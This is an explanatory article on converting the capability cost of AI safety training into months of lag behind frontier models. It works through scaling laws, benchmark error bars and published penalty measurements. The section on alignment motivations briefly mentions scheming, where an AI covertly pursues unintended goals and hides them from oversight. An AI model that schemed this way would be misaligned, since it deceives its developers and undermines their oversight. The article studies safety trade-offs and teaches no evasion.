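# How to convert an AI capability penalty into months of frontier progress

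## What the conversion does and the quantities it needs

A capability penalty is the capability an AI model loses, or the extra resources needed to train it, because its developer made a training choice for the sake of safety. The baseline is the same model trained without that choice. Researchers tend to state the penalty as a percentage or a multiple. For example, the safer model might score 10 percent lower on a test, or need twice the computing power to reach the same score. A developer can convert the penalty into months of frontier progress to see how far behind its competitors the choice would put it. If the penalty is worth four months, a developer that would otherwise be level with the best in the field gets a model about as good as the best models were four months earlier.

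One worry behind such choices is scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines as covert misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers or deployers did not intend and conceals this from human oversight. The remedies vary in how much they disturb ordinary training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a mild one, adding synthetic text to the pretraining data so that the model starts out better aligned. The loss in general capabilities appeared marginal. The size of the penalty matters because, according to the paper, developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that adds little complexity and takes away little capability.

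Much of the literature calls the penalty an alignment tax or a safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum, includes developer time, extra compute and decreased performance in the tax. It describes two extremes: no tax, where a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one, and the maximum tax, where alignment destroys all the performance. A figure in months is useful only between these extremes, because the lag is zero with no tax and infinite with the maximum tax.

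### Compute, benchmarks and the frontier

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations. The largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as GPQA Diamond, a collection of PhD-level science questions. Within months or a few years, the best models reach the top of the scale and the score no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting a single capability number to each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its zero point and unit are conventions, like those of a temperature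 scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A scaling law is an empirical rule that links performance to training compute. The classic performance measure is the training loss, roughly the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the usual form, L ∝ C^(−κ), where L is the loss, C the compute and κ a constant fitted to data. Under such a law, multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. If κ were 0.05, every doubling of compute would cut the loss by about 3.4 percent, however much compute the developer started with. The conversion therefore uses the logarithm of compute.

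Developers also get more out of each operation over time. Software progress is the yearly factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability. At a factor of 3, a capability that took 900 units of compute two years ago takes 100 today. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early version of the idea. It measured how far a developer would have had to scale up the training methods of 2012 to reach the capabilities of 2018. The paper estimated a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute for the largest experiments. Actual compute had risen 300,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 25 for efficiency.

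The frontier is the set of the most capable models released by a given date. The lag is the calendar time between the frontier reaching a capability level and the penalised model reaching it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same kind of measure in an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Each capability level in that model has a reference arrival date, and a policy's delay at that level is how many months after that date the level is reached under the policy. The lag may differ from one capability level to the next, though the simple formulas hold it constant.

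### From lost performance to lost time

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, divides the burdens of alignment into three types. A performance tax is the drop in some capability from the unaligned pretrained model's level, Z, to the aligned model's lower level, Z′. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

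Leike had rough figures for the development and time-to-deployment taxes from work at OpenAI. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months, which fell to three once the team could reuse data and code. InstructGPT's first version scored lower than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning. In other cases, alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, which makes the performance tax negative. Leike preferred to measure the performance tax as extra compute at the time of use, and he thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market. For AI systems that do alignment research and don't have to compete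 for customers, he could imagine accepting ten or even a hundred times the compute.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can compete with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready as soon as they are or not much later. How much each matters depends on the contest. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system improves itself explosively and gives its owner a decisive advantage, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, AI systems come to dominate the economy gradually over several decades, and the date matters little compared with cost and performance.

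The conversion expresses a performance tax as time, turning a shortfall in performance-competitiveness into a shortfall in date-competitiveness. This is possible because frontier models improve over time, so a model somewhat worse than today's best is about as good as the best model of some earlier month. Anyone with a dated record of frontier scores can find that month.

An extra compute requirement also fits the scheme, although in Leike's terms it is a development tax. A developer with spare money and chips can pay for the doubled compute and avoid falling behind, but one with a fixed budget has to train a weaker model, which turns the development tax into a performance tax.

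The resulting figure is separate from the time the alignment work itself takes. Suppose a safer method leaves a model three months behind in capability and also requires two extra months of testing before release. The frontier keeps moving during those two months, so the model is five months behind on release day.

### Two routes to a figure in months

Route A starts from the compute multiplier m, the factor by which compute must rise for the penalised method to match the unpenalised one. If the penalised method needs twice the compute, m = 2. Economists of AI also measure improvements in terms of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) compares a smaller model that has some enhancement with a larger one that lacks it, and values the enhancement as the ratio of their training compute. The multiplier m applies the same measure to a loss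 of capability instead of a gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines a function f(C) for two training algorithms A and A′, such that A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C. If A is the penalised method and A′ the unpenalised one, f(C) is the multiplier m. Because f depends on C, a multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold in a full-sized training run.

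The other input to Route A is g, the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows in a year. A developer that keeps pace with the frontier multiplies its own effective compute by g^t over t years. With the penalised method it reaches today's frontier capability once its effective compute has grown by the factor m. Setting g^t = m and taking logarithms gives t = ln(m) / ln(g) in years, or:

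months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

If g = 16, there are four doublings a year. A doubled requirement then delays the developer by 12 × ln(2) / ln(16) = 12 × 0.693 / 2.773 = 3 months, the time one doubling takes.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies related reasoning to the whole industry. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The paper assumes that when compute growth slows, growth in the time horizon slows in proportion, and it calculates how much later each capability milestone would arrive.

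Route B leaves compute out. It divides the score drop d by v, the frontier's yearly gain on the same scale:

months = 12 × d / v

If the safer model scores 10 points lower on a scale where the frontier gains 40 points a year, the lag is 12 × 10 / 40 = 3 months. This figure means little unless the frontier climbs the scale at a steady pace, which rules out benchmarks that the best models have nearly completed. Ho and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate the gaps between companies. The frontier on their scale was gaining 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which converts to about 4.4 months. They concluded that the leading labs were probably a few months apart.

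The two routes agree when the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. The scaling slope, k, is how much the score rises per unit of the natural logarithm. A multiplier of m then lowers the score by d = k × ln(m) points, while the frontier gains v = k × ln(g) points a year. Dividing d by v cancels k and leaves ln(m) / ln(g), which is Route A. So a developer that starts from a score drop can convert it to months without knowing the scaling slope, provided it knows how fast the frontier is rising on that scale. It needs the slope only to work out how much compute would recover the lost points. If the two routes give very different answers, either the straight line fits poorly or one of the inputs is wrong.

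### How well anyone knows the inputs

The score drop is usually the most reliable input, because the developer can train a model both ways and run the same tests on each version. The frontier's yearly gain on a broad index is also fairly reliable. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has advanced linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for their own scale, which would change the 4.4 months above only to 5.3 or 3.6. The scores of individual models are less precise. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, runs from about 159 to 165 on the ECI, a range equal to about five months of frontier progress. A penalty worth a few weeks would be too small to detect with an interval that wide, unless running both versions on identical tests cancels much of the error.

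Researchers can track the training compute of the largest models reasonably well, but their estimates of efficiency growth are much rougher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute grows about fivefold a year. For efficiency, it cites an estimate of two to six times a year and calls such estimates highly uncertain. An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter attributes the uncertainty to poor data, because developers often don't disclose the training compute of particular models and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Multiplying the two growth rates puts g, the annual growth in effective compute, between 10 and 30. Route A is less sensitive to this range than it might seem, because it uses the logarithm of g. A doubled requirement converts to 3.6 months if g is 10 and 2.4 months if g is 30, so a threefold difference in g changes the answer by about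 a third.

The scaling slope is the weakest input. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate it for only three families of Meta's openly released Llama models, and the values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. They were suspicious of the lowest value, which came from the newest family, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

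## Measuring the penalty and stating it in a usable form

Measuring a capability penalty means subtracting one model's score from another's. The hard parts are deciding what to compare and telling a real drop from chance.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer first needs a baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as it was before safety training, and *SAVeR²* (2026) does the same for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is convenient because the developer already has the earlier model. But the comparison attributes every change in scores since then to safety, and Sun and colleagues name several other causes of lower scores, including data curation, optimiser settings and the calibration of refusals. A cleaner baseline is a second model that gets the same data, compute and tuning effort,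 with only the safety-motivated part left out.

Differences in tuning effort can distort the measured penalty and are easy to overlook. *Alignment Pretraining* added its synthetic documents to a public training dataset whose creators had tuned it heavily for certain benchmarks, so almost any addition, safety-related or not, could lower those scores. Likewise, if a developer spends months on the ordinary recipe and a week on the safer one, the measured penalty includes the difference in effort as well as the difference in method.

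The two methods also have to be compared at the same level of safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers to harmful questions from 60.4 to 0.8 percent and lowered average reasoning accuracy by 31 points. SafeChain cut the share only to 30.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Because DirectRefusal made the model much safer, these figures don't show that SafeChain would lower accuracy less at the same level of safety. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, avoids this problem by fixing the safety target first. In a reanalysis of data on small text classifiers, Canale calculated the compute needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10 percent, which rose with model size.

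Next is the inference budget, the compute a trained model may use for each answer. On Leike's preferred measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the tax is 100 percent if a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to regain its lost performance. If the developer gives the safer model this extra compute without reporting it, the penalty seems to disappear. The penalty can also look larger than it is. DirectRefusal's training examples contain short, fixed reasoning, so a model trained on them may reason less about mathematics problems too, and longer reasoning might restore some of its lost accuracy. Recording the average answer length would help show whether this had happened.

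The choice of tasks can change the sign of the result. InstructGPT had lower benchmark scores than GPT-3, but human raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) preferred its outputs 85 percent of the time on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering, which are overrepresented in public datasets, made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. For Route B, the tasks also need a dated record of frontier scores. If the test includes questions that the safer model refuses by design, part of the drop comes from its refusal policy rather than a loss of ability.

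### Three readings of "10 percent"

Suppose the baseline scores 60 percent and the safer model is "10 percent worse". The phrase could mean that the score fell by ten percentage points, that it fell by a tenth of its value, or that the model makes a tenth more errors. In the last case, the error rate rises from 40 to 44 percent, which leaves a score of 56 percent. The table gives the score in each case and the lag if the frontier gains 40 points a year on the test.

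| Meaning of "10 percent" | Score after starting at 60 | Lag | Score after starting at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percentage points | 50 | 3.0 months | 80 |
| A tenth of the score | 54 | 1.8 months | 81 |
| A tenth more errors | 56 | 1.2 months | 89 |

The longest lag is two and a half times the shortest, even though the models are the same. The gap is wider near the top of the scale, where a starting score of 90 drops by ten, nine or one point, depending on how the penalty is defined. On an index with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI, the penalty only makes sense as a drop in points.

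Some published papers mix up points and percentages. Huang and colleagues write that SafeChain reduced average accuracy "by 7.09%". Accuracy fell from 63.40 to 56.31, which is a loss of 7.09 points, or 11 percent of the original score, and a 19 percent increase in errors. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a fall in misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent as a 36 percent improvement, although the rate fell by 36 points, or four fifths. Relative figures exaggerate a loss most when the starting score is tiny. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 3.33 to 0.79, a loss of 76 percent of the score but only 2.5 points.

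In Leike's usage, a 10 percent penalty would mean extra inference compute, not a lower score. Anyone who reports a penalty as a percentage therefore needs to say what the percentage measures. Giving both scores is better, because a reader can work out every version from them.

### How much of the drop is chance

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is roughly how far the measured score typically lies from the score on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

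With 200 questions and a score of 60 percent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.0346, or about 3.5 points. The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, √2 × 3.46 = 4.9 points, because both scores vary. So if the same model were tested twice on separate draws of 200 questions, its scores would typically differ by about 4.9 points by chance alone. By the usual 95 percent standard, a drop must exceed 1.96 × 4.9 = 9.6 points to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The ten-point drop in the table barely passes, while the six-point and four-point drops don't.

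A paired comparison gives a more precise estimate from the same 200 questions. The developer gives both models every question and records the difference on each one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference, so their difficulty no longer matters much. Suppose the baseline answers 120 correctly and the safer model 108, a drop of six percentage points, and that only the baseline is right on 20 questions and only the safer model on 8. The standard error of the difference is then √((28/200 − 0.06²) / 200) = 0.026, or 2.6 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. An unpaired analysis of the same scores would give an interval from −3.7 to 15.7 points, which includes zero.

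A model's answers to the same question also vary between attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and finds that in paired comparisons it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison at a score of 50 percent needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against steadying scores by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the noise from the choice of questions.

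Adding questions also reduces the standard error, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Miller's planning formula gives the smallest gap a test can detect 80 percent of the time, which is a stricter standard than reaching significance once. In one of his examples, a paired test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. He estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, even under favourable assumptions.

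Error bars are often too narrow. Questions about the same passage, or translations of the same question, aren't independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Testing on many benchmarks also raises the risk of a false positive. With seven independent benchmarks and no real penalty, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30 percent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every comparison a researcher runs, including those left out of the write-up.

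None of these methods accounts for randomness in training. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce slightly different models, so a narrow paired interval applies only to the two models compared. To learn how much of the measured difference comes from the method, the developer has to repeat the training, which often takes too much compute. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and the researchers couldn't repeat the runs with different seeds.

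### Penalties that researchers have measured

InstructGPT is an early example. Mixing pretraining data into its feedback training recovered most of the loss, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, two reading-comprehension datasets, and on French-to-English translation. It overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. A simpler remedy, penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from the original, didn't repair the losses even at 100 times the usual strength. The mixing used eight times as many pretraining examples as there were rounds of feedback training, so part of the capability penalty shifted from lower scores to higher training costs.

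Huang and colleagues measured larger losses in reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes through the data, then tested it on the GPQA science questions and on 1,000 harmful prompts. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Safety dataset | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
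| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.59 | 35.35 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.59 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 55.56 | 40.40 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 55.56 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 49.49 | 34.85 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 49.49 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

All three models came from the same base model, which scored 40.40 on GPQA before any reasoning training. DirectRefusal pushed two of them below that score, erasing the gain from reasoning training on this test. SafeChain's effects varied more. DeepSeek32B lost only one point, perhaps because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled what it already wrote. However, its harmful answers fell the least of any model that became safer. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer.

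The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be chance, but the smaller SafeChain losses are less certain. The 7.09-point average drop for s1.1-32B gives equal weight to GPQA, MATH500, which has 500 problems, and AIME24, which has only 30. The ten-point fall on AIME24 amounts to three problems. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the average drop is about 4.5 points, so the 95 percent interval just includes zero. A paired analysis might settle whether the drop is real. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

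*Alignment Pretraining* found a smaller penalty in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1 percent of the training data. After identical further training, the baseline averaged 0.49 on seven benchmarks, and the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining averaged 0.45. Two versions that saw them only near the end averaged 0.47. Seeing the documents throughout pretraining also reduced the share of misaligned choices from 34 to 9 percent when a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

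The losses behind that four-point average varied widely. The model lost 11 points on each of ARC Easy (school science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), but none on instruction following. It lost an average of about 7 points on the four benchmarks for which the original dataset had been tuned, and 1 point on the other three. This pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that any new material would have disturbed a finely tuned mixture. If they are right, the penalty due to safety is smaller than four points, and a developer could recover some of the loss by retuning the mixture. But without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the pattern has this cause or is ordinary variation between runs.

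Sun and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on separate benchmarks and found that the same safety training could barely affect the score on one and sharply lower it on another. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on safety examples lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 73.50 to 72.00. Its GPQA score didn't change, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 64.33 to 57.30. Mixing in general data, the kind of remedy that had worked for InstructGPT, lowered the IFEval score further, to 53.42, and increased the time for this stage of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

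The paper's own method removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with a sample of general tasks. It kept IFEval at 63.03 and took 2 hours 56 minutes. The paper's headline "average gain" combines safety and capability scores, so a developer calculating a lag has to use the separate benchmark results.

### No loss, or a gain

Some designs aim to avoid the penalty altogether. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest second persona to audit the model and puts it in an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer can switch off. The paper claims a "zero alignment tax" because the main model is exactly as it was before when the adapter is off. This claim follows from the design, so it needs no benchmark, but it covers only the main model's capability. Running the audits still takes compute.

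*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an online forum, argues that alignment work can make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind InstructGPT. It made models less toxic and far more useful, and companies with little interest in alignment adopted it to stay competitive. The essay also cites a 2022 Anthropic paper reporting that alignment training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. Huang and colleagues found losses at 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the penalty.

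Commenters on the essay raised two objections that bear on measurement. The first was that the safety part of the training may not deserve credit for the rise in capability, which would probably be at least as large if a company told its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. The second was that spending on alignment is still a tax, even when the score rises, if a lab could improve capability more cheaply in some other way. The essay's authors replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities.

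Both objections are about the baseline. Feedback training produces a large gain over a raw pretrained model. But a developer deciding whether to add a safety measure would train on feedback anyway, so the right comparison is a model with the same feedback training and no safety measure. The essay doesn't make this comparison, and its examples don't show whether safety measures themselves improve capability.

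A measured gain in capability should be recorded as a negative penalty. *SAVeR²* counts the penalty as zero whenever the score holds or rises, which is reasonable for a single result but biases an average. Suppose a method has no effect on capability and each measured difference has a standard error of 3.5 points. About half the measurements will show a gain by chance, and recording those as zero produces an average penalty of 1.4 points when the true penalty is zero. If negative values are kept, the errors cancel out over many measurements, and a real gain converts to a negative lag.

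### What to report

A usable statement of a penalty might look like this:

On a benchmark of 800 questions, the baseline scored 60.0 percent and the safety-trained model scored 54.0 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.4 to 8.6, paired by question). Both models have 70 billion parameters, and each was trained once, using 10²⁵ operations. Each model gave one answer per question and could write at most 16,000 tokens (fragments of words).

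The figures are invented, but each item is useful for the conversion. Readers need the metric and the starting score to choose the right frontier record and find where on the scale the drop occurred. Model scale matters because a penalty in a small model may not carry over to a large one, and because anyone restating the drop as a compute multiplier needs to know how much compute the models started with. The inference budget shows that neither model had extra compute at inference. A developer comparing two safety methods should also report the safety level each one reached.

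If the frontier gains 40 points a year on this benchmark, the drop converts to a lag of 1.8 months. Converting the ends of the interval the same way gives a range of 1.0 to 2.6 months, which reflects only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

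## Turning a score drop into a compute multiplier

Route A requires the multiplier m, which measures how much extra compute would make up for the drop in score. A drop from 60 to 54 percent doesn't give m directly, so the developer estimates it by working out how much compute the ordinary recipe would have needed to match the penalised model. If half the compute would have been enough, m is about 2. The developer can find that smaller amount from the baseline's training loss, the scores of smaller models or a published capability scale.

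### Inverting a loss curve

Loss falls during training, so each loss value corresponds to a point in the baseline run. If the penalised model finishes with the loss that the baseline reached after 94 percent of its training, the penalised method used its compute 94 percent as effectively as the baseline.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses this measure to assess a safety method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The method is meant for knowledge that can do both good and harm, such as virology, which a developer may want to offer only to some users. GRAM adds small modules to the network during pretraining and directs much of what the model learns from virology papers into one of them. The developer can then switch off that module for users without permission. The penalty is any loss of performance on the "core" data, the ordinary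 text that every user's version should handle well. It doesn't include the loss of virology knowledge, which is the purpose of the method.

The paper defines the compute ratio, CR, as:

CR = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the penalised model's final loss on text held back from training, and ℓ₀ is the baseline's. The fitted curve L(s) gives the baseline's loss after s training steps, and its inverse L⁻¹ gives the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Because the baseline's size is fixed, steps are proportional to compute.

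Roland and colleagues measured the baseline's loss about 100 times at equal intervals and fitted the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−p), where A, s₀ and p are constants. Its inverse is L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/p) − s₀. Many scaling laws add a floor below which the loss can't fall. They left it out so that a model with a lower loss than the baseline still gets a finite ratio, above 1, which means a negative penalty. They also used the fitted curve to estimate the baseline's steps from its final loss, instead of using the actual number, so that any bias in the fit affects both the numerator and denominator and cancels.

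Small differences in loss can mean large differences in compute. Suppose a baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.00, and the fit gives p = 0.05 and s₀ = 0. A penalised model finishes at 3.01. The baseline reached that loss after 10,000 × (3.00/3.01)^(1/0.05) = 9,356 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.94. Raising the loss by a third of one percent is equivalent to losing 6 percent of the compute. At a loss of 3.03, the ratio would be 0.82.

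In their smallest test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They treated four topics, including alien encounters, as the knowledge to isolate, and the other 44 as core data. GRAM's core compute ratio was 0.94. The multiplier is the reciprocal:

m = 1 / CR = 1 / 0.94 = 1.06

A developer using GRAM in this setting would need about 6 percent more compute to match the baseline on core data. The researchers repeated the training three times and report a 90 percent interval of 0.91 to 0.97 for the ratio, which puts m between 1.03 and 1.10.

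The researchers compared GRAM with several alternatives. Data filtering trains a separate model for each group of users, leaving out the topics that group may not access. The adapter method trains one model on core data, then adds a small set of weights for each topic. Unlearning trains a model on everything, then tries to erase a topic. DEMix, an earlier modular design, gives each topic a module of equal size and has no large shared module. The last column of the table shows how well each model predicted stories on the removed topics after the researchers briefly retrained it on those topics, as an attacker might. A low figure means the removal withstood this retraining.

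| Method | Core compute ratio | Multiplier m | Ratio on removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.30 |

Unlearning has the same small multiplier as data filtering but gives much less protection, since brief retraining restored nearly everything it had removed. Data filtering's multiplier is small only if the developer needs one model. Serving five groups of users takes five training runs with data filtering, but only one with GRAM. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would have to split it between the five runs, so the multiplier for each model would be about 5 × 1.04 = 5.2.

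GRAM's penalty depends on how strictly it separates the knowledge. One setting controls how often text on the isolated topics also updates the shared part of the network. Raising it from never to always improved the core ratio from 0.90 to 0.97, which lowers m from 1.11 to 1.03. It also raised the ratio on removed topics after retraining from 0.78 to 0.97, so retraining restored almost all of the removed knowledge. Any report of GRAM's multiplier should therefore include this setting.

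The researchers also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, computer code and scientific papers. GRAM stayed close to data filtering throughout this range, and the gap between filtered models and the baseline on core data stayed small. Training software often processes several small batches of data before each update to the model. At 200 million parameters, GRAM's core ratio was 0.94 when all the batches behind an update held the same kind of data, and 0.99 when they held a mixture.

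The ordinary baseline was also sensitive to this choice and scored only 0.95 without mixing. Against that baseline, GRAM's multiplier is 0.95/0.94 = 1.01 instead of 1.06. Most of the apparent penalty came from the batching rather than from safety, although each figure comes from a single run.

The two methods must also use the same total compute, not just the same number of steps. In the larger experiments, GRAM's extra modules made some steps use more compute, so the researchers shortened its training to keep the totals equal. A developer that compares equal numbers of steps has to adjust the multiplier for the difference. If each step of the safer method uses 10 percent more compute, a multiplier of 1.06 becomes 1.06 × 1.10 ≈ 1.17.

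Taking the reciprocal also assumes that the penalty stays proportionally the same as compute increases. A ratio of 0.94 means that the baseline could match the penalised model with 94 percent of the compute. The multiplier is instead an estimate of how much more compute the penalised method would need to match the baseline, and nobody has done that run. For GRAM the difference in scale is only 6 percent, so the assumption hardly matters. For DEMix, the multiplier of 4.0 assumes that the method would be just as inefficient with four times the compute.

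Another problem is that the curve comes from a single model size. A large model partway through training has usually used more compute than a smaller model would need to reach the same loss, so the reciprocal tends to understate m when the penalised model is far behind.

### Why equal loss need not mean equal ability

The loss is an average over every word or word fragment in the test text, and most of these are easy to predict. When Roland and colleagues switched off the virology module, the loss on a sentence about a herpes virus rose for words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely changed for function words. Two models can therefore have the same average loss but different abilities. One might be slightly worse at everything, while the other is much worse at the few steps that decide whether a proof or a program works.

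The measurement also comes before most of the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later instruction training or human feedback would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation of knowledge. They say loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks but may not give a complete picture. The pretraining curve is of little use for a penalty that arises after pretraining, such as the declines in reasoning that Huang and colleagues measured, because the models' loss on ordinary web text might show little of the damage.

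Inverting a loss curve therefore works best for changes to pretraining, where the developer has a full record of the baseline's loss. The developer can check the result by comparing the penalised model's benchmark scores with those of a baseline trained with 1/m of the compute. If the scores differ widely, the loss understates or overstates the penalty.

### Bracketing with models of known compute

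A developer that has benchmark scores instead of losses can look for an unpenalised model with the same score and less training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* calls its measure of an enhancement, such as web browsing or a better prompt, the compute-equivalent gain. This is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the enhanced model and C′ is the compute an ordinary model would need to match it. For a loss of capability, the procedure runs in reverse:

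1. Train the baseline with compute C and record its score.
2. Train the penalised model with the same compute and record its lower score.
3. Find the smaller amount of compute, C′, with which the ordinary recipe reaches the lower score.
4. Divide to get m = C/C′.

If no model has exactly the right score, models that score above and below it still set limits on the multiplier. The paper relied on published results and could often give only a limit. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model picked the best. It outscored the version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times the compute and did not use this method, so the gain was more than 26. In another, fine-tuning on scientific papers brought a 62-billion-parameter model almost level with a model that had taken nine times the compute, so the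 gain was below 9. The same reasoning works for a penalty. If the penalised model beats a baseline trained with a quarter of its compute but loses to one trained with half, m is between 2 and 4.

Losses are easier to bracket than gains because the comparison models are smaller than the model under test. A baseline might use a tenth of the full run's compute, for example, while measuring a gain at the frontier could require a model larger than any that exists.

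Between two known points, the developer can interpolate. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then:

m = R^(d/D)

R is the ratio of compute between the two baselines, D is the gap between their scores, and d is the penalised model's drop below the larger one. The paper gives an example of a gain, in which checking every step of a model's reasoning during training, instead of only the final answer, raised its score on a maths test by 8 points. Without this change, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. The gain was therefore worth a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8, in compute.

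We can convert the invented report at the end of the previous section in the same way. The baseline used 10²⁵ operations and scored 60 percent, and the safer model scored 54. Suppose the developer also trains a second baseline with 10²⁴ operations that scores 24 percent. Then R = 10, D = 60 − 24 = 36 and d = 60 − 54 = 6, so m = 10^(6/36) ≈ 1.5. The 95 percent interval for the drop ran from 3.4 to 8.6 points, which converts to multipliers of 1.2 to 1.7.

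### Where bracketing goes wrong

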